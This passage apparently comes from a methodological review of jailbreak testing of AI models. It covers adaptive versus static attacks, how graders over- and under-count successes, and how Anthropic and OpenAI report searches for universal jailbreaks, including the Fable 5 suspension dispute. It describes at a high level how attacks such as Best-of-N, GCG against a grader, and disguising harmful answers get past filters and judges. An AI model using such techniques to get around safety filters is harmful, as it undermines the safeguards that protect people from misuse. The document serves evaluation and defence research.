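That calculation assumes that all requests are equally easy, so five real repetitions would probably succeed less often than calculated, and adapting may still have helped. The two published rates aren't enough to separate the effect of adapting from that of repeating. *MT-JailBench* (2026) similarly notes that a higher ASR for a multi-turn attack may come from better prompts, better decisions during the conversation or a larger budget.

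*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google study, tested an attacker model that had ten turns to jailbreak its target. After each turn, the attacker learned whether it had got past the monitor and obtained a harmful answer. In the initial experiments, this worked no better than repeating the first turn ten times independently. Improving the attacker's instructions had a clearer effect, raising its success on a single turn from 20% to 26%.

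Adapting seems to help most when a defence has a specific weakness to find. The reinforcement-learning attacker that Nasr and colleagues used on Data Sentinel failed at first, then found a few prompts that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that beat the defence. Repeating its early prompts would have been much less likely to succeed.

Results also depend on how testers allocate the tries. Nguyen and colleagues compared a fictional template with automatic rewriting on Vicuna 7B, another small open model. With one answer for the template and up to 25 for the rewriting, the template scored 32% and the rewriting 64%. With up to five answers for each, the template scored 66% and the rewriting 16%. The change also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that testers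 publish success at several budgets, along with the number of searches, the stopping rules and any calls to other models.

### The case for static tests

Static tests are much cheaper to run at scale. AI4I sent 46,956 disguised requests to each of its first two models, but gave up on running PAIR against Fable 5.1 because of the cost. FAR.AI, an independent research group, also left adaptive attacks out of the first version of its leaderboard, partly because they are often more complex and expensive. Testers can use the low cost per prompt to cover more subjects and repeat the test for each new model version.

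Tests with fixed prompts are also easier to repeat. A developer can send the same prompts before and after updating its safeguards and see which answers change. An adaptive search may take a different path each time, and Nasr and colleagues saw large differences between runs of theirs. A change in an adaptive search's attack success rate could therefore come from chance as well as from the model.

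Using the same prompts on every model also makes comparisons simpler, provided nobody has trained one of the models on those prompts or written them to defeat a particular model. Adaptive tests can adjust to each target, but a newer target can look weaker because it faced a better attacker model. Franco hasn't retested Fable 5 with the newer attacker used on Fable 5.1, and accepts that the change of attacker makes the size of the gap between the two models uncertain.

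Failing a static test is strong evidence that a model has a weakness, because anyone with the prompt can probably exploit it, but passing is much weaker evidence of safety, as GPT-5 Mini's prompt injection results showed.

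## How much does the figure depend on the grader?

Different graders can produce very different attack success rates (ASRs) for the same saved answers. In an experiment by Bin Safi, the rate ranged from 1.0% to 24.8% across graders given identical text and instructions.

### Five types of grader

Keyword matching, the least resource-intensive method, counts any answer without a known refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier, such as HarmBench's, learns from labelled examples and outputs a verdict or a risk score. A prompted model, such as StrongREJECT's grader, is a general-purpose language model that follows a written rubric. Human experts can also read the answers. Testers can also measure task performance by checking whether the model's help works, as Anthropic does in its rewind-attacker test of cybersecurity tasks.

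Evasive and partly helpful answers cause many of the disagreements between graders. For example, an attacker might ask for a phishing email, and the model might write a story about a character who sends one. The story describes the character's pretext in general terms but never includes the email. The table shows how each type of grader would probably treat this hypothetical answer.

| Grader | Likely verdict | Reason |
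|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | Success | It contains no refusal phrase |
| HarmBench's classifier | Failure | It is too vague to be a clear attempt |
| StrongREJECT's rubric | 0.375 out of 1 | It rates 2 out of 5 for specificity and 3 for convincingness |
| Human who accepts partial help | Success | It gives some relevant information |
| Human who requires usable detail | Failure | It gives nothing the attacker could use directly |
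| Measured task performance | Failure | There is no email to test |

The two human verdicts reflect different labelling instructions. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), labellers rated answers from 1 to 5, and a 3, meaning partial help with caveats or missing steps, counted as harmful. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also counts answers that people labelled "partially successful" as successes. But at FAR.AI, Timm and colleagues told labellers to look for specific, usable guidance and to reject generic answers.

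Measuring task performance gives the best evidence of what an attacker gained, but it requires a result that testers can check safely. Timm and colleagues didn't check whether answers about weapons were accurate. They cite recent research suggesting that more capable models lose little of their ability when jailbroken. If so, empty jailbreaks would be less common in those models than in the older ones that Souly and colleagues tested.

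Nguyen and colleagues compared three graders on eight attacks against three small open models. For attacks that translated requests into less common languages, keyword matching gave an attack success rate of 96.0%, a trained classifier 62.7%, and a model using StrongREJECT's rubric 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the answers from one model, Vicuna, and found that in 31 of them it had misunderstood the request and simply translated it back into English, which keyword matching counted as a jailbreak.

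The classifier was sometimes more lenient than the rubric, but it was stricter on an attack based on a fictional template. It counted no successes for that attack, while the rubric gave an attack success rate of 37.3%. Readers therefore can't convert one grader's rate into another's by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

### How grading errors change the rate

Let $\alpha$ be the true share of answers that are successful jailbreaks. The grader's true-positive rate, or TPR, is the share of real jailbreaks that it flags. Its false-positive rate, or FPR, is the share of all other answers that it flags by mistake. Real jailbreaks then contribute $\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha$ to the reported rate, and mistakes contribute $\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$. On average, a test with one try per request will report

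$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR})=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

FAR.AI measured both error rates for its own grader, which sends three grading prompts to GPT-5.4-mini. An answer counts as a success only if it scores at least 0.75 for both compliance and relevance and contains at least half of the harmful details in a rubric for that request. Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers to check the grader. Reviewers then re-examined the 84 answers on which the grader and the label disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and changed 18 labels.

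Against the final labels, the grader had an FPR of 2.3% and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks, so its TPR was 76.4%. If the true rate were 2%, the grader would report about 3.8%:

$$0.764\times0.02+0.023\times0.98\approx0.038.$$

If the true rate were 50%, it would report about 39%:

$$0.764\times0.50+0.023\times0.50\approx0.39.$$

The grader therefore makes a very robust model look worse than it is and a weak model look better. The errors cancel out at a true attack success rate of about 9%. At a true rate of 2%, about 60% of the reported successes would be mistakes, because harmless answers far outnumber harmful ones and even a small false positive rate produces many false alarms.

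The missed jailbreaks could also lower FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks, which must succeed on at least 75% of the requests in a subject. In biology, the grader missed 20 of 60 real jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the threshold. The grader must do better on some attacks, since FAR.AI did find universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, but FAR.AI may have missed others.

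The error rates in the full test may also differ from those in the sample. For the two models that often gave harmful help, FAR.AI labelled roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged answers. If unflagged answers made up a much larger share of the full test, the grader would have missed more than 23.6% of jailbreaks overall.

### Equal accuracy can hide different errors

A grader can be equally accurate on two equally safe models and still produce different ASRs for them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of each model's answers are harmful and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. The table shows the error counts that their figures imply for 100 answers from each model.

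| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers flagged | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Reported ASR | 46% | 60% |

Most of the grader's mistakes on model A are missed jailbreaks, which lower the ASR, while most on model B are false alarms, which raise it. Overall accuracy counts both kinds of mistake the same way, so it can't show whether the ASR is too low or too high.

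Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding that two graders often misclassified one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful help, but rarely made that error with other models. Attacks that add strings of nonsense to a request can cause the same problem, because they may produce confused answers that some graders wrongly count as successes.

FAR.AI's grading error rates were similar for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, so these errors probably didn't distort the comparison between the two much. FAR.AI couldn't measure a miss rate for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, because the final labels included no real jailbreaks of either. The labellers had read 100 randomly chosen answers from each of these two models, so the absence of jailbreaks is still good evidence that both resisted the attacks.

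### Checking apparent successes by hand

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) describes a much larger comparison with human labels. The researchers ran five attack methods on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests. StrongREJECT's fine-tuned grader, a trained version of its rubric grader, picked out apparent successes. The researchers labelled 2,370 of these themselves and hired people to label the rest of a 6,642-answer sample. When they reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed 95% of the time with the labellers' judgement of whether the answer was harmful.

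The labellers rated only 1,437 of the apparent successes as harmful, or 22%. (The paper accidentally swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.)

The researchers blame three kinds of shift between the answers used to validate a grader and those it meets in a jailbreak test:

- **Attack shift:** attacks can produce distorted text unlike the answers in the validation set.
- **Model shift:** a grader validated on one model's answers may struggle with another model's style.
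- **Data shift:** some subjects are harder to judge, such as subtle propaganda compared with explicit violence.

They then tested four other graders on 2,746 of the answers, half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. HarmBench's classifier, which had agreed with people on about 93% of its original validation set, was only 45% accurate on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% accurate on Gemma 27B's.

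Graders would be more reliable in an ordinary test than these results suggest, because the researchers left out every answer that StrongREJECT's grader marked as safe, including the plain refusals that are common in most tests and easy to recognise. But an ASR depends on the apparent successes, so mistakes among those answers can greatly inflate it. We can't tell from the study how many jailbreaks StrongREJECT's grader missed, because nobody labelled the answers it marked as safe.

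To correct an ASR, the researchers multiply it by the grader's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. In one comparison, this moved an attack called Best-of-N from the highest ASR to the lowest. Best-of-N makes small random changes to a request and tries it up to 10,000 times, which gives the grader many chances to make a mistake. For single answers, the correction gives

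$$\text{precision}\times\text{ASR}=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha,$$

which can't be higher than the true rate $\alpha$. It removes false alarms but doesn't add back missed jailbreaks, so the corrected figure may be too low.

The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. They also suggest using requests that are easier to grade. The graders' average accuracy was 70% on the 41 easiest requests, compared with 57% overall according to the text and 53% according to a figure caption. Some improvement was inevitable because the researchers chose those 41 requests for high grader accuracy.

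### Graders that miss harmful help

Missed harmful answers can distort the figure more than false alarms do. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested graders on 596 human-labelled answers from HarmBench's validation set. A dedicated classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful, so it overstated the number of successes by about 17% (97.4 / 83.5 ≈ 1.17). Three language models prompted to act as graders caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers.

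Bin Safi's study, published in November 2026, shows that a grader can miss nearly every jailbreak without an obvious sign of trouble. The graders sorted 3,600 fixed answers, in four sets of 900, into refusals, evasions, harmful compliance and gibberish. The table gives results for the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. The compliance rate counts only harmful compliance, while the non-refusal rate also includes evasions and gibberish.

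| Grader | Compliance: Qwen2.5 | Compliance: Gemma 3 | Non-refusal: Qwen2.5 | Non-refusal: Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 0.0% | 38.4% | 20.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7% | 0.9% | 52.4% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.1% | 5.7% | 61.4% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2% | 7.4% | 54.8% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reference) | 16.9% | 14.2% | 52.0% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% | 58.7% | 32.6% |
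| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.7% | 17.9% | 58.9% | 35.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24.8% | 18.2% | 61.2% | 34.3% |

Llama 3.1 8B labelled none of Gemma 3's 900 answers as harmful compliance, yet its labels matched the reference grader's on 78.0% of them. Most of the answers were refusals, so a program that labelled every answer a refusal would have matched on 71.6%. A developer who checked only overall agreement might trust a grader that could not detect a successful attack.

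The three smallest graders mostly labelled harmful answers as evasions. The rubric described evasions as answers that deflect into fiction, general overviews or disclaimers without harmful detail. Several attacks put real instructions inside a story or a historical account, and Bin Safi suggests the small graders reacted to the style and overlooked the content. They also had to answer with a single word, without reasoning first, but the study didn't test whether this affected their accuracy. Size alone doesn't explain the results, since GPT-OSS-20B found slightly more compliance than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

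The reference grader may have missed harmful answers too. People labelled about 100 of Qwen2.5's answers. Their labels gave an estimated compliance rate of 27.1% for the full set, compared with 16.5% from the reference grader on the same sample. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that the graders with higher rates were more accurate.

Changing the grading rules can change the non-refusal rate even when the grader stays the same. For example, if a model is asked how to steal card data and explains how to protect it, the answer could be labeled a refusal or an evasion. With Claude Opus 5 as the grader, labeling such answers as evasions raised Qwen2.5's non-refusal rate by 8.9 points. Two more corrections to the labels brought the total increase to 16.4 points, from 42.3% to 58.7%, while the compliance rate barely changed. The reference grader's non-refusal rate differed by a similar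 amount, 15.3 points, between two public request lists, MaliciousInstruct and AdvBench.

Bin Safi recommends publishing eight things with any jailbreak rate:

1. the exact grader, its size, and how it combines repeated verdicts
2. the number of answers given each label
3. the full rubric and the effect of any revisions
4. the rule for answers that neither refuse nor give harmful help
5. the temperature settings and how often the grader disagrees with itself
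6. the source of the requests and how the testers filtered them
7. the details of any human labelling, or a statement that there was none
8. both the compliance rate and the non-refusal rate

The label counts are especially useful because publishing them takes no extra work. Llama 3.1 8B's counts for Gemma 3 were 720 refusals, 180 evasions and no compliance. A careful reader who saw those counts would have checked the evasions by hand.

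### When a new grader changes the ranking

In Nguyen and colleagues' results, Llama 2 looks more vulnerable than Vicuna to PAIR, the automatic rewriting attack, under the trained classifier but less vulnerable under the rubric. The classifier gave attack success rates of 60% for Llama 2 and 44% for Vicuna, while the rubric gave 8% and 34%. The two methods also selected answers differently when an attack produced several, so the reversal may not come entirely from how they graded the answers.

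*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* shows a similar reversal for two Claude models. An automatic scorer flagged apparent successes during the attacks, and a panel of five models rechecked them. Franco gives the share that the panel confirmed, so readers can work out the rates before rechecking. These figures combine the tree search and the persuasive rewriting attack.

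| Model | Flagged by the first scorer | Confirmed by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 10.6% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | about 10.0% | 8.2% |

Opus 4.8 looks slightly more vulnerable than Fable 5.1 before the recheck, but clearly less vulnerable after it. Qwen3.7 Max produced the first tree search scores for Opus 4.8, while the attacker model itself produced them for Fable 5.1. This difference probably explains some of the reversal, and it makes the panel's comparison more trustworthy than the original one.

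The panel's members disagreed widely, however. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20.0% of the 6,840 attempts as harmful, while GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% of the same attempts as harmful. Franco's requirement that four of the five agree reduces the influence of any one grader, but agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, graders were almost unanimous on some requests and still consistently disagreed with the human labels.

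### What developers disclose about their graders

In the jailbreak section for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes the scoring standard but doesn't name the grader or publish a rubric, label counts or error rates. Anthropic also doesn't name the grader in its StrongREJECT section for Claude Opus 4.

FAR.AI's measured false-positive rate shows how large the grader problem OpenAI warned about could become when attackers get many attempts. If a grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers and its errors were independent, a model that never gave harmful help would appear to fail on 21% of requests after ten attempts at each and 90% after a hundred. Real graders tend to repeat their mistakes on similar answers, so the increase would probably be smaller.

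Attackers can also target a grader directly. Gao used GCG, the automatic search for character strings, against a classifier with public weights. The attack changed the classifier's verdict on 21 of 30 harmful answers that it had confidently identified as harmful.

OpenAI is more open about grading in another part of the GPT-5.6 card, where it estimates how often the model will break content rules in ordinary use. It warns that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. It estimates 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 conversation turns, but a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless turn in 10,000 would produce a figure of about ten per 100,000 even if there were no violations.

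The independent testers disclose more. FAR.AI publishes its labelling instructions and its error rates by subject and model, while Franco names all five panel members and the voting rule.

### Comparisons with a fixed grader

An imperfect grader can still rank models correctly if its error rates are the same for each of them. Subtracting one model's expected ASR from another's gives

$$\text{reported gap}=(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\times\text{true gap}.$$

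With FAR.AI's overall error rates, the reported gap between the models would be about 74% of the true gap, but their order would still be correct.

There is good evidence that some graders are consistent enough to give a stable overall rate. Bin Safi ran the reference grader three times on Qwen2.5's answers, and the compliance rate stayed between 16.6% and 17.0%. The verdict varied between runs for 12.1% of the 900 answers, but these changes largely cancelled out. They would cancel out less reliably in a small test.

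All eight graders in Bin Safi's main comparison also found more harmful compliance from Qwen2.5 than from Gemma 3, even though their absolute rates varied widely. A reader who compared Llama 3.3 70B's rate for Qwen2.5 (12.2%) with Claude Opus 5's rate for Gemma 3 (19.9%) would conclude the opposite. The human labels don't show which model is safer, because they put the rates at 27.1% and 28.2% with wide margins of error.

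*Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) provides another example of a stable ranking. GPT-4o gave three models safety scores of 90.8%, 90.1% and 62.4%, and Claude Opus 4.7 gave them 95.3%, 91.4% and 67.2%. Both graders scored the weakest model well below the other two, but the gap between the top two was 0.7 points with GPT-4o and 3.9 with Claude Opus 4.7.

Two graders can agree on most answers and still produce very different ASRs, especially when attacks rarely succeed. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed on 92% of answers to a persuasion attack. They rated 98% and 93% of the answers as harmless, so the ASRs were 2% and 7%. If a developer switched from GPT-4o-mini to Claude Sonnet 4.6 between model releases, the ASR could more than triple without any change in the model.

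## How do developers report attacks on the whole product?

For biological and cyber misuse, recent system cards report tests of the whole product, including its filters, alongside model-only scores. Testers mainly want to know whether a universal jailbreak exists and how much work it takes to find one. They usually report the effort they spent and what they found, rather than an attack success rate (ASR).

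### Why developers look for universal jailbreaks

According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a novice trying to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon would need detailed answers from a model on nearly every step of a long process. The answers would also have to be reliably accurate, because a novice can't check them. A universal jailbreak could provide all of this, while an attack that works on one question helps with one step.

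Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is

$$0.6^{10}\approx0.006,$$

or less than 1%. With a universal jailbreak the steps are no longer independent, because an attack that works on one will probably work on the rest. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation, which also allows for partial answers, and call it illustrative. A real attacker might find some of the missing answers elsewhere.

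OpenAI similarly argues in its GPT-5.6 card that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort rises steeply and the model's output gets worse.

An ASR is also hard to interpret when people write the attacks by hand. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of their testers' prompts against a model with no safety training, and only about 16% produced a sufficiently detailed harmful answer. Many testers had changed the meaning of the question to get it past the filters. Safety training lowered the rate to about 14%, so a reader who saw only that figure might have greatly overestimated the training's effect. Adding filters on both the input and the output lowered the rate to 0.5%.

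### Anthropic's 2025 bounty

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic trains on examples a model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version for rewards of up to $15,000, and about 183 took an active part. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get harmful answers to all ten of the CBRN questions they were given.

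For each question, a grader had a list of details that an unguarded model usually gives. An answer passed if it earned at least half of the unguarded model's average score. Testers could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, although nine passed on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report passed on more than five. Only four reports passed on the hardest question, compared with more than 30 on the easiest, so a different choice of ten questions could have changed the result.

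The most successful attacks mostly exploited the grader. Some testers reworded a question until it seemed harmless, and others elicited very long answers that scored points because of their length. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest, which would make the filters stronger than the half-detail results imply.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a mistake in how Anthropic had connected the filter to the product, which let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. Testing the model or the filter alone would not have revealed this mistake.

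The system in the bounty was too strict to release because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on claude.ai. The result therefore showed that filters could withstand a large group of attackers, but not that a usable product could.

In a later summary, Anthropic says people found one universal jailbreak in a bounty on the first generation of classifiers. The summary describes universal jailbreaks as consistent strategies that work across many queries, but doesn't give the pass mark. The 2025 paper reports no universal jailbreak, so the bounty was probably the public challenge Anthropic held in February 2025.

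### The January 2026 system

In further tests, Anthropic found two kinds of attack that got past its first-generation classifiers. One scattered a forbidden request through harmless material, and the other made the model disguise its answer so that a filter checking only the answer would miss the harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a new filter, the exchange classifier, that checks the answer together with the request. Anthropic then reduced the compute this filter needed by adding a first stage that screens all traffic using less compute. In the final version, this first stage reads the model's internal activity.

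The new tests used eight CBRN questions. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of the questions, and as universal if it did so on all eight.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk attacks | Universal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
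| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | None |

The production version faced an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks and refused only 0.05% of real queries in a month-long trial. These results are much better evidence about a usable product than the 2025 bounty.

The table provides weaker evidence that the production version is harder to break than the last generation. At the last generation's rate of 13 high-risk attacks in 695,000 queries, testers would expect about 3.7 in 198,000. If successes occurred independently, they would find one or none about 12% of the time even if the production version were no stronger. Under the same assumptions, they would expect 1.1 universal attacks and find none about 32% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between some of these tests.

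The result depends heavily on who does the testing. The two-stage version withstood the bounty, but according to a footnote, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The paper is also less precise about this version's bounty result, saying only that no attack got all the answers at a "similar" level of detail to an unguarded model, which could be a stricter standard than half the detail.

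### OpenAI's automated search

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about a month on 1,000 of them. OpenAI then tested the best attack on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, and counted how many tasks the attacker could solve with the jailbroken model. The attack had to get past all the safeguards over hundreds of steps in which the model used software tools.

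| Test on CyberGym | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the jailbreak, blocking off | 83.6% |
| With the jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
| With the jailbreak, early safeguards on | 10.0% |
| With the jailbreak, after further fixes | 0% |

The first two rows show that the jailbreak barely affected the model's ability, but some attacks on Anthropic's filters lowered it much more. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of those attacks to a science test, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. An attacker would generally prefer OpenAI's kind of jailbreak, if it could get past the filters.

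The early safeguards stopped this attack on most tasks, but a 10.0% failure rate is still serious for a reusable attack on hacking tasks. OpenAI says the later 0% applies only to this attack. It developed the fixes after seeing the attack succeed, so the 0% shows that the fixes worked but doesn't estimate how the safeguards would do against a new jailbreak.

OpenAI also gave four private red-teaming firms access for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026. If an attack produced forbidden output on multiple examples, it passed the first screening and OpenAI then tried it on longer benchmarks. OpenAI reports in the card that it dealt with all the firms' findings before launch, but not how many there were or how long each took. In separate tests, the UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round.

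GPU-hours are a poor measure for comparing these searches. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra lists about 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of its automated search, which is lower than the number for GPT-5.6 but doesn't mean that Astra received less testing. The figure counts only the computing used by the model under attack, not by the attacker models, and OpenAI says its attackers have become more efficient.

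### The severity criteria for GPT-6 Astra

Four private firms also attacked Astra's safeguards, and OpenAI reports that they found no jailbreaks that met its severity criteria. There are two criteria, which OpenAI applies in order:

1. **Coverage gain:** how much behaviour that OpenAI's policies should block does the jailbreak make available?
2. **Capability loss:** if there is a gain, how much worse does the model perform while jailbroken?

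For cybersecurity, the firms' attacks were first tested on a small part of ExploitBench, a benchmark of software exploitation. OpenAI uses the full benchmark to measure how much ability the model loses and to help decide a severity rating.

These criteria filter out empty jailbreaks, but they leave a lot out. An attack that unlocked one dangerous task might cover too few tasks to count, even if the attacker needed help only with that task. OpenAI says elsewhere in the card that it also tracks these task-specific failures, but the firms' headline result doesn't report them separately. An exploitation benchmark could also miss help with other parts of an attack, such as staying hidden after a break-in.

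Unlike Anthropic's draft severity framework, the criteria don't include the time or skill needed to find the attack. The card's section on the firms' work also doesn't give the minimum coverage gain, the largest acceptable loss of ability, the hours spent, or the benchmark used for biology. A reader can't tell whether the firms found nothing or found several attacks that fell just short of the criteria.

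OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, so "no jailbreaks that met these criteria" describes only the four outside firms' work. OpenAI says it put mitigations in place and is still testing them against new attacks. Its internal testers could read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' policies, while the outside firms could see only which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. This difference in access may help explain why OpenAI found more.

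### What counts as universal

Anthropic, OpenAI and FAR.AI set different thresholds for calling a jailbreak universal.

| Source | Stated meaning | How the testers applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 bounty | Works reliably on the vast majority of queries in a subject and gets detailed answers | All ten questions, with at least half of an unguarded model's detail |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Works consistently on a majority of target queries in a subject | All eight questions, with at least half of the detail |
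| Anthropic, on Claude Fable 5 | Broadly bypasses the safeguards and unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities | No number given |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Works on many different forbidden requests without being redesigned | Multiple examples, then longer benchmarks |
| FAR.AI, July 2026 | Enables misuse across a broad set of queries in a subject | More than 75% of requests in at least one of five subjects |

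An attack that gets detailed answers to seven of eight biology questions would count as a high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's January 2026 test, but not as a universal jailbreak. It would count as universal under the threshold used by Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, because it succeeds on 87.5% of the questions. It would probably also pass OpenAI's first screening.

Anthropic's working test is also stricter than its own definitions, which require success on only a majority or "vast majority" of queries. In the 2025 bounty, nine reports passed on more than six of the ten questions, which is a majority. The paper's conclusion that nobody found a universal jailbreak therefore depends partly on the requirement for full detail, which no report met on more than half of the questions.

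### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reported that the US government forced Anthropic to disable both models three days after launch over a disputed jailbreak. Anthropic said the jailbreak was not universal.

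The order was an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published the same day, said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. The company said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in thousands of hours of testing, but that somebody probably would eventually.

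The government's side gave a different account. Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the order. It also cited a Semafor report in which a person close to the White House said Amazon had told the government about the jailbreak. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, didn't confirm the details. Anthropic's statement doesn't mention any request for a fix.

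Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, confirmed that the report came from Amazon researchers. Unlike the first statement, it also said that in one case the model had written code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic said every other model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks of its cyber filters into three groups. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request that the filters block only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of such behaviours. Anthropic placed all the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 in the minor group.

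Anthropic argued that the technique worked on few kinds of task and that it gave attackers nothing new. The second claim has better support, because Anthropic compared the results with those of other models. The first is less certain because, although finding flaws in code is only one kind of task, an attacker could try the technique on many different programs. Anthropic's own draft framework gives a higher severity score to jailbreaks that work on several targets, but neither of its posts reports how well the technique worked on other code. Anthropic also supplied most of the public technical detail, and it had an obvious interest in the outcome.

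Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the restrictions ended on 30 June, after the Commerce Department reviewed the national security concerns. Fable 5 returned the next day.

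Even if Anthropic's report of no universal jailbreak was accurate, it didn't settle whether the product was safe enough to sell. The company pointed out that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak should lead to action. The draft severity framework came out of this dispute.

### What "none found" rules out

A search that finds nothing can still put a limit on how easy a jailbreak is to find. Suppose testers have the same small chance of success in every hour, and would find a universal jailbreak after $m$ hours on average. The chance that they find none in $T$ hours is

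$$e^{-T/m}.$$

This falls below 5% when $m$ is less than about $T/3$. Anthropic's 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak therefore rule out an average search time below about 580 hours, with 95% confidence. The average could still be 600 hours, which ten people working full time would reach in a week and a half.

Even that limit assumes all hours are equal. Anthropic's best estimate for the 2025 bounty was 4,720 hours of work (range 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 for each of the 183 active testers. Some surely did much more, but that average is a weak test for attacks that take one person far longer to develop, and the only universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

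The limit also applies only to attackers like the testers. A bounty hunter who can collect the reward for half the detail has little reason to keep improving an attack, but a determined criminal might keep going. The experts who broke the two-stage version had better tools than most people in the bounty. However, testers with grey-box access can see which filter stopped them, so it is more reassuring when they fail to find a jailbreak than when ordinary users fail.

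When FAR.AI searches for a universal jailbreak and finds none, it publishes a minimum cost for an attacker who uses the same method and adds that the true cost could be far higher. But the method uses only static attacks, so an attacker who adapts could still succeed at a lower cost.

Fixing a known jailbreak doesn't change these limits much. If a product has twenty undiscovered universal jailbreaks and testers find and fix one, nineteen remain. The next one may take little more time to find than the first, unless the fix also blocks related attacks. OpenAI's 0% on CyberGym and Anthropic's 99% for the technique in the Amazon report can't show whether it does, because both come from rerunning the original attack.

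A better check is to let testers search again after the fix and measure how long they take to find the next jailbreak. Anthropic did something like this with the exchange classifier, which it built to stop two whole kinds of attack. New attackers found high-risk vulnerabilities about half as often per query as before, though this estimate is very rough because it rests on only two successes. OpenAI also kept testing GPT-5.6 with the UK AI Security Institute after each round of fixes. By launch, OpenAI had worked to fix every jailbreak the institute had reported, but the institute still expected further testing to find similar ones.

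## What do independent testers find on the same models?

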